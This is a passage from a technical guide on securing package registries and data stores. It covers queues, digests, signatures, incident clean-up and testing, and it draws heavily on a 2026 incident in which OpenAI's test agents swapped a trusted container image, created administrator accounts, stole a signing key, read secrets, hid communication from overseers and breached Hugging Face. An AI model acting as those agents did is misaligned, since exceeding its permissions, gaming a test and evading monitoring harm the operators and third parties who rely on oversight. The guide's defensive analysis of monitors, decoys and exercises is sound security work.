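The free-rider article proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds every release for a few days before distributing it. If scanners can read the queue, they can check each release before anyone relies on it. The registry can also notify the project's maintainers, who may realise that none of them made the release. This would make a stolen publishing token much less useful to a thief, who can currently use one to reach users within minutes. The store should also run queued releases in its own sandboxes, because holding them doesn't help if nobody examines them.

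### Security fixes

A waiting period can also delay a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security updates immediately and applying its wait only to ordinary updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The npm installer lets users exempt chosen packages and warns them when the wait blocks a security fix, according to its release notes.

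Many projects already take much longer than three days to install fixes. In Maven, a system for sharing Java packages, *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found a median delay of 73.2 days among projects that used Dependabot's security updates, so three more days would add about 4 per cent. For projects that had configured regular version updates, the median was 10.4 days, and three more would add 29 per cent. These well-maintained projects are probably also more likely to set a wait, so the exemption matters most to them.

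An attacker could try to exploit the exemption by describing a hostile release as an urgent fix. The store should therefore grant the exemption only when an independent database lists the flaw and the version that repairs it, and should still scan that version before releasing it.

### Why a name isn't enough

After the wait, a reader usually asks for an upload by name, such as version 1.4 of the bird survey's charting library. Someone with enough access may be able to attach that name to different content.

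The attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx began this way. Both projects' automated workflows used Trivy, a security scanner, and referred to it by a name that could be changed to point to different code. Attackers exploited this to obtain the projects' publishing tokens, then used them to upload malicious versions to PyPI.

Old releases can have a similar weakness. One Python release may include separate files for different computers, and until July 2026 an author could add files to a release on PyPI at any time. Someone who stole the author's token could therefore have added a hostile file to a version that people had trusted for years. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that PyPI knew of no such attack but now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. The rule inconveniences projects that add support for a new version of Python to an existing release. When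 PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages for files supporting Python 3.14, it found only 56 projects that had added one after the 14-day limit.

A digest identifies a file by its content. A project can keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every package it uses. The installer computes the digest of each file it downloads and stops if it differs from the listed one.

A lock file also stops a project from automatically picking up a hostile new version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs at the time of the attack took the latest version. But a locked project doesn't receive fixes automatically either, so someone has to update the lock file.

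### The swapped image in OpenAI's archive

On 9 July 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's hacking tests replaced a trusted container image in the company's internal package archive, as described earlier. The agent's task was to break into another container. If the test system started that container from the agent's image, the agent could run any command in it and appear to have solved the task.

Related agents uploaded the replacement image to an outside storage service, using a customer's login details they had found in a public archive of pasted text. The package archive then fetched the image from there. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. But if the test system had created or restarted a suitable container and requested the image by name, it could have received the agent's version and run it automatically.

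Fetching by digest would have exposed the swap. A container image consists of layers, which are bundles of files, and a manifest, which lists each layer's digest. The manifest has a digest of its own, so that one value identifies the whole image. The test system could have used it as follows:

1. Before testing starts, the trusted builder of the image records the manifest's digest in the test's configuration.
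2. The test system asks the archive for the image with that digest.
3. It computes the digest of the manifest it receives and stops if the two differ.
4. It downloads the layers and compares each with its digest in the manifest.

The agent's image had different layers, so its manifest had a different digest. The system would have stopped at the third step despite the trusted name.

The expected digest has to come from somewhere the agents can't change. If the test system had looked up the trusted name's current digest in the archive, it could have received the digest of the agent's image, and every later check would have succeeded. The builder also has to approve a new digest whenever the image changes, even for a small security fix.

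### Signatures and build provenance

A digest shows that two files are identical but not who made them. To show who made a file, the publisher can sign its digest with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Traditionally, publishers had to protect a private key for years, and readers had to find out which public key belonged to which publisher.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, avoids keeping long-lived keys. If the bird survey's coding agent releases version 1.5 of the charting library through an automated build on GitHub, the process works like this:

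1. GitHub gives the build a short-lived statement of its identity, which names the repository and the workflow.
2. The build creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. Sigstore checks the identity statement and issues a certificate that links this identity to the public key for about ten minutes.
4. The build signs a statement containing the library's digest, then discards the private key.
5. Sigstore adds a record of the signature to a public log, which lets outsiders notice signatures that nobody expected.
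6. A reader computes the digest of the downloaded file, checks the signature, certificate and log entry, and compares the identity with the expected one.

Without the final comparison, a file signed by a stranger's repository would pass too.

The signed statement can also contain build provenance, such as the version of the source code and the system that built it. SLSA, a set of standards for software builds, defines levels for how much a reader can rely on this information. The first build level only requires provenance to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the author's build script, so that a hostile script can't forge its own provenance.

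PyPI calls its version of these signed statements an attestation. Dustin Ingram announced in *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that maintainers can publish attestations with their packages and that installers can verify them through a dedicated service. PyPI connects attestations to Trusted Publishing, in which a build proves its identity and receives a short-lived token, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishing after the attacks.

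A valid signature does not show that a package is safe. PyPI (2024) reported that in December 2024 attackers published hostile versions of the Python package Ultralytics, first by compromising the project's build workflow and later by using its PyPI token. A signature from the compromised workflow would be valid, because it would come from the project's real workflow. Someone who steals a maintainer's account can likewise make the real workflow build and sign hostile code.

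A missing attestation can still be a useful warning. If a project has always published through one workflow and a new version arrives without an attestation, someone may be using a stolen token. The store can quarantine that version and ask the maintainers about it. This will sometimes delay a maintainer who has legitimately changed build systems.

Signatures help readers only if their software checks them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* reports that no coding agent uses Sigstore before installing a package. It's better to build the check into the installer or the store than to rely on each agent to run it.

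Provenance also helps after an attack, because an owner who knows which run produced a malicious table can quarantine everything else from that run without touching other uploads.

### Withdrawing an upload

Deleting a hostile upload doesn't remove the copies that others have downloaded or recover the passwords it stole. The owner needs to do the following, in this order:

1. Stop serving the upload and stop whoever is writing it. A quarantine is enough at first, because the owner can reverse it if the report turns out to be wrong.
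2. Preserve evidence. Save the upload, its provenance and the access logs where neither readers nor agents can reach them.
3. Find every copy and cache. Search for the digest, then for other uploads from the same account or run, since an altered copy has a different digest.
4. Notify everyone who downloaded it. Tell them which versions were affected, when they were available, what the code did and how to check for it.
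5. Replace exposed credentials. This includes every password, token and key that the code could have read, even if there is no sign that anyone used it.
6. Rebuild affected machines from approved files, checked by digest, and not from a cache that the attacker could have changed.

Some steps may have to overlap. In the s1ngularity attack, the attackers kept their access for an hour after the packages were removed. An owner who knows that someone is using a stolen password should replace it immediately.

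Copies are often hard to find. Many organisations run mirrors, which periodically copy a registry so that local users can download from a nearby server. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on such mirrors, and 72.34 per cent of the cases it examined persisted long after discovery. PyPI (2025) introduced status markers that installers and mirrors can read automatically, including one for quarantined projects, but a marker works only if the mirror checks for it. Other packages may also contain a copy. According to *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, people were still using one npm package that contained a repackaged infected component after the infection had become public.

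Notifying everyone who downloaded a file can also be difficult, because people can download from a public registry without an account. The registry can publish a warning but can't contact each person. A private store that gives each agent a separate identity can contact the operator of every agent that fetched the file.

### OpenAI's clean-up

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its package archive at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the hacking tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, at 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. An owner who suspects the agents writing to a store should suspend them before starting a long investigation, even though this may interrupt harmless work.

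Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled the repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also shut down six groups of containers that agents had started.

Preserved evidence helped to identify who had attacked Hugging Face. Before removing the agents' files from the outside storage service, OpenAI saved copies, which contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the same storage account in its own investigation. If responders had deleted the files without saving copies, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same attack.

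Rebuilding the archive couldn't change the models' training, which had reinforced unauthorised communication, so OpenAI also had to withdraw the models involved. It reported that all work with this family of models had stopped by 23 July, but then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

The company restored compromised machines to a clean state and began rebuilding the affected computing cluster, database and storage. It had already rebuilt the archive once, on 6 July, but agents resumed messaging there two days later. This time it removed the archive from the research environment. Removing the archive is more reliable than repairing it, but researchers then need another way to get software packages.

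### The key material left in the cache

On 13 July, agents stole the key that the archive used to sign administrators' tokens. They left it in the readable part of the cache mentioned earlier, together with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens.

On 19 July, agents used these files to regain control of the archive. They ran on a different internal model, which was from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had different final training. From the archive they reached other systems, including a service that stored passwords and keys, where agents read 956 secrets.

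The second group could use the key to produce a fresh token at any time, so it didn't need to rediscover the original flaw or contact the agents that had exploited it, and no one needed to leave a hidden program running. Deleting the forged tokens or the accounts made with them wouldn't have helped while the archive still accepted the key.

The owner has to replace the signing key itself, which cancels every token made with it. Honest users then have to log in again. The owner also has to search caches for the old key and any tools left with it. A digest search won't find a key that someone has encrypted or copied into another file, so it's safer to discard the whole cache and refill it from trusted sources. OpenAI couldn't have done this during its first clean-up, a week before the theft, but a cache that expired every day might have deleted the files before the second group arrived.

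### Current rules at PyPI, npm and Hugging Face

The three services release uploads quickly by default and rely mostly on action afterwards:

| | PyPI | npm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No general wait | Optional approval by a person | No general wait; scans start when files arrive |
| After a report | Reversible quarantine, sometimes automatic; then removal | Removal, often with a harmless placeholder under the same name | Warning labels on files; removal after review |
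| Warning users | Status markers and public advisories | Advisories in GitHub's database | Scan results beside files |

PyPI can also ban the reuse of a removed project's name, which stops an attacker from uploading a new package under that name to reach people who still have it in their settings. A project's owner can yank a faulty release to discourage its use, but installers can still fetch it, so yanking isn't enough for hostile code. PyPI also acts on credentials exposed elsewhere. When attackers in the Shai-Hulud campaign against npm exposed some PyPI tokens, PyPI revoked them although it had no evidence of misuse.

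PyPI has few people to enforce these rules. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, it employs one full-time safety engineer, who works with a handful of volunteers and outside reporters. PyPI also stores about 36 TB of files from deleted releases and abandoned uploads, roughly as much as it serves, so removing a package from the index doesn't necessarily destroy the evidence.

Since May 2026, npm, which GitHub owns, has offered staged publishing. An automated build can upload a release, but a person has to approve it with a second proof of identity before anyone can install it. Staged publishing is optional, so it doesn't protect users of projects that haven't turned it on. GitHub also makes high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to react if a thief has taken over the account.

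An author can normally withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of publishing it. After that, npm restricts withdrawals because other projects may depend on the package, but its staff can still remove malware. The 72-hour window was an early reason for waiting before adopting new packages, because a project that adopted one immediately could break if the author withdrew it.

A package can avoid a registry's quarantine by making the installer fetch a component from somewhere else. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes settings that block components from web addresses, local files or code repositories. Version 12 of npm's installer blocks components from web addresses and code repositories by default.

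Hugging Face scans files for malware and dangerous pickle functions, and shows the results. In 2024 the security company JFrog noted that Hugging Face labelled such pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them. Allowing downloads helps researchers who need an old model and can open it in isolation, but an automated program may never check the label. When ReversingLabs reported the two damaged but malicious models described earlier, Hugging Face removed them within a day.

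## Measuring whether the checks hold

A data store can have every check described so far and still let harmful uploads through. A rule may have a gap, two checks may share a weakness, or an alarm may go off without anyone acting on it. The owner therefore needs to estimate how often the checks fail together and how long people take to notice.

### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose each attempt to get past a check succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives:

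chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A check that lets through one attempt in 10,000 sounds strict, but an attacker with enough attempts will probably get past it:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 17,600 | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

The figure of 17,600 is rounded from the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed in its replay of the July 2026 intrusion. The 83 per cent only illustrates the formula and doesn't estimate the agents' chances. Many of the actions weren't attempts on a check, and the rest were spread over many different checks. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed.

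The actions weren't independent either. According to noze, the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, the day they got in, so success gave them more to try. Agents also learn from failures, which raises p. But an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an unchanged file if the scanner always gives the same file the same verdict.

To keep the chance of even one success in 17,600 attempts at 1 per cent, a check could let through only about one attempt in 1.75 million. Limiting the number of attempts is usually easier. An operator that gets 100 attempts at the original check has a 1 per cent chance of getting one through, provided the limit covers all of that operator's agents combined.

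Repeated attempts also give the owner more chances to notice. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm, 17,600 attempts will set off about 18 alarms on average, which helps only if someone responds to them.

### When two checks miss the same uploads

Suppose two checks each miss 5 per cent of hostile uploads. If their failures are independent, the second check misses 5 per cent of what the first one missed, so together they miss 0.25 per cent. If they tend to miss the same uploads, together they can miss up to 5 per cent, in which case the second check catches nothing that the first one missed.

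The owner can test whether the two checks fail independently by running both on every test file, including files that the first check rejects. If each check misses 100 of 2,000 hostile test files and the failures are independent, both checks should miss about five of the same files. If the owner finds 60 that both missed, the combined miss rate is 3 per cent, twelve times the 0.25 per cent expected from multiplying the two rates.

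Programs written by different people don't necessarily fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

If several scanners share a parser and it skips part of a file, they will all miss that part. Adding a second parser brings back the risk that the store checks one interpretation of a file and serves another. The store can avoid this by using the second parser only for comparison and rejecting any file that the two parse differently.

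Two reviewing agents that use the same language model are likely to make the same mistake when given a misleading description. Models from different companies may differ more, though they are trained on much of the same public text. Combining checks that use different evidence is probably better. For example, a comment that causes a model to classify code as harmless doesn't change a sandbox's record of network connections.

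A shared credential can defeat several checks at once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the 956 secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included sensor credentials from the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the monitoring, but an attacker with such credentials might be able to. The owner should keep the monitor's credentials in a separate system with different administrators, even though this slows maintenance.

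OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, and argues that agents would have to get past all of them at the same time. But attackers who can keep what they gain can defeat the controls one at a time. The agents that took over OpenAI's archive on 19 July used a key that other agents had stolen six days earlier. Regularly replacing credentials and rebuilding machines makes this harder.

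### Testing every path into the store

The simplest test uses a harmless sample that every scanner should flag. Antivirus companies have long used the EICAR test file, a 68-character string that their products treat as a virus by agreement. The owner can send such a sample through the website, the automated build, the mirror that copies another store, and every text field long enough to hold it. Each sample should have its own serial number, so the owner can search caches and previews for any copy that got through.

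This test can reveal a path that someone forgot to connect to the scanner. OpenAI's archive had several easily overlooked paths, including folder names and the files it fetched itself. But because every scanner recognises the EICAR file, the test doesn't show that a scanner can detect an unfamiliar attack.

Parsers need a different test, called fuzzing, in which a program generates malformed files automatically:

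1. The owner supplies some valid files, such as small tables and images.
2. The program alters them, for example by changing a length, repeating a setting or cutting a file short.
3. The store's converter opens each altered file in a sandbox, while a tool records which parts of the converter's code run.
4. The program keeps the files that reached new parts of the code and alters them further.
5. The owner saves every file that caused a failure and tests it again after each software update.

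Fuzzing can try millions of files overnight, but it finds only failures that the test can detect, such as crashes. The HDF5 file that made Hugging Face's worker return its own settings didn't need to crash anything, so catching it would also have required a rule that the converter must never open a file outside the upload. The agents' other HDF5 technique read past the end of the data, and fuzzing is good at finding that kind of bug when a memory-checking tool is running.

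### Replaying old attacks

An owner can also replay a recorded incident and see which alarms go off. Elastic built mock data from public reports of the Hugging Face intrusion and ran it through its own product, which grouped the scattered alerts into a single attack. The test is weak evidence that the product would have caught the real intrusion, because Elastic was testing its own product on data it had made, and already knew what the attack looked like.

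A replay of an attack should keep the attacker's encoding. According to noze, an ordinary search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the key the agents had used to scramble their traffic. A replay with the secrets in plain text would greatly overstate how well that search works.

OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so the claim doesn't show how the monitor would handle an attack nobody has studied. Anthropic's new monitors would have missed its own model's hostile package. An owner with records of several incidents should use some to write the rules and keep the rest only for testing.

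### Decoys and attack exercises

The owner can also leave decoy passwords in the store's own systems, as an analyst does in a sandbox, and set an alarm for when someone tries one. If each place has a different decoy, the one used shows where the attacker has been.

Decoys are useful because agents' individual actions may not look alarming. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob Lee writes that the agents' early probes of Hugging Face each fell below the threshold for escalation. He recommends fake credentials, package registries and groups of machines, arguing that agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Lee co-wrote the post-mortem he summarises and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm. He doesn't measure how often agents fall for decoys, but these agents collected credentials in bulk, so they would probably have picked up some fake ones too. The owner has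 to keep a list of the decoys, or staff may waste a day investigating one.

In an attack exercise, AI agents try to break a stated rule, such as "a read-only account can't create anything that another account can see". OpenAI recommends running such exercises continuously, because several unrelated changes over a few weeks can combine to create a security gap. An agent can repeat the exercise after every change, which would be tedious and expensive for people to do.

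OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out, so an exercise can cause an incident. The owner should run the exercise on a copy of the store with invented data, no real credentials and no outside connections. Someone outside the test environment should be able to stop every agent at once. The copy may lack mistakes that have built up in the real store, so the owner also needs to compare the settings of the two.

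### What a clean test result can show

Suppose the owner tries 3,000 hostile uploads and the checks catch all of them. The miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

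If none of 3,000 test uploads gets past the checks, the owner can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this calculation, three divided by the number of trials, the rule of three. If one upload gets through, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent.

If the checks miss 0.1 per cent of harmful uploads, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. So even if the owner's test finds no misses, an attacker who tries as many times could still succeed.

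A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a check holds. After OpenAI rebuilt its archive on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The approximation is poor for so few attempts, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the rate at which such attempts would succeed, at 95 per cent confidence. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through the archive.

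The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Three thousand variants of one hostile package may all test the same weakness. If the owner instead tries 100 examples of each of 30 kinds of attack, the limit for any one kind is about 3 per cent, and there is still no limit for kinds that weren't tested. Attackers also change their methods after seeing a defence, so the owner has to keep adding new attacks to the test.

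### How quickly people reacted in July 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face show how long a failure can last, even at companies with monitoring tools and security staff:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First note in OpenAI's archive, 12 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| Agents become administrators of the archive, 26 June | Responders find evidence of this, 5 July | 9 days |
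| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt archive, 8 July | Alert that leads to the shutdown, 19 July | 11½ days |
| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5½ hours |
| A Hugging Face worker returns its own settings, 11 July | Agents' last recorded action, 13 July | 58 hours |

An owner should decide in advance when to start timing an incident. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its description of how long the incident lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half.

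At least one of OpenAI's longest delays came after detection. Responders found the message board on 27 June, only a day after the agents became administrators, but let the test continue. If OpenAI had measured only the time from alert to investigation, this response would have looked like a success. The owner should also record what responders decide and later check whether they were right.

Another useful measure is how often outsiders discover a problem before the owner does. On 17 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents might be responsible.

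Hugging Face also had warnings but didn't respond to them fast enough. Its first disclosure said that a language model sorting its security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the compromise. noze's summary of the later timeline says that several tools produced signals but the alerts' severity was not raised, so nobody had a full view of the attack while it was happening. techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. That account is less reliable because it dates the containment to 16 July, three days after it happened. The accounts are consistent if the system connected the signals but rated them too low to alert anyone. The intrusion happened largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

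OpenAI has set time limits for alerts from its monitor of models' reasoning. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

Under the same limits, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 13:03. OpenAI's timeline records the agents reading the 956 secrets at 14:43 and taking over an underlying machine at 15:59, so that pause might have prevented both. These limits are goals, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets them.

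The limits also require responders to stop a test after an alert unless they have proof that the alert is false, whereas in June they needed proof that it was serious before stopping. This will interrupt some harmless work, but a data store can limit the disruption by pausing only new uploads from the suspected agents, so that other people can keep working.

### Signs of a failing check

Ordinary records can show signs of failure, such as a write that nobody can explain, before anyone finds a hostile upload. The owner can count each day's writes by accounts that should only read, and the total should be zero. At OpenAI, such a count could have revealed the file that an agent wrote on 20 April, more than three weeks before the first note. The owner can also compare the store's list of new files with what each agent's task was supposed to produce.

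New folder, package and account names are also worth reviewing. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts in OpenAI's archive within about 20 minutes of getting access. A daily list of new administrators would have shown both accounts the next morning, and the owner could have asked who created them. A busy public registry gets too many new names to review them all, so its list should include only accounts with special powers and names that unusually many agents start to use.

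A rising number of errors may mean that an agent is looking for a way through. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, so a store that logged only accepted uploads would have lost much of the evidence. The type of error also matters, because fifty badly formatted dates probably come from a confused agent, while five requests for a machine's internal address need immediate attention. Elastic lists other traces of automated attackers, such as repeating an action that has already worked or following a skilful step with a meaningless command. A sudden fall in errors can be just as serious, because it may mean that a scanner has stopped working and is no longer rejecting anything.

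Machines that open uploads should contact very few addresses, so the owner should compare each machine's connections with those it normally needs and treat an unfamiliar address as a strong warning. Lists of known bad addresses don't help much, because commands can come through services with good reputations. According to noze, the agents sent commands through more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public service for capturing web requests, as well as through text-sharing sites and Hugging Face's own datasets. Elastic also recommends watching for a file-processing program that starts a command shell or a download tool, which an ordinary conversion rarely requires. If a converter does this and contacts an unfamiliar address within a few minutes, the owner should disconnect the machine before looking for an innocent explanation.
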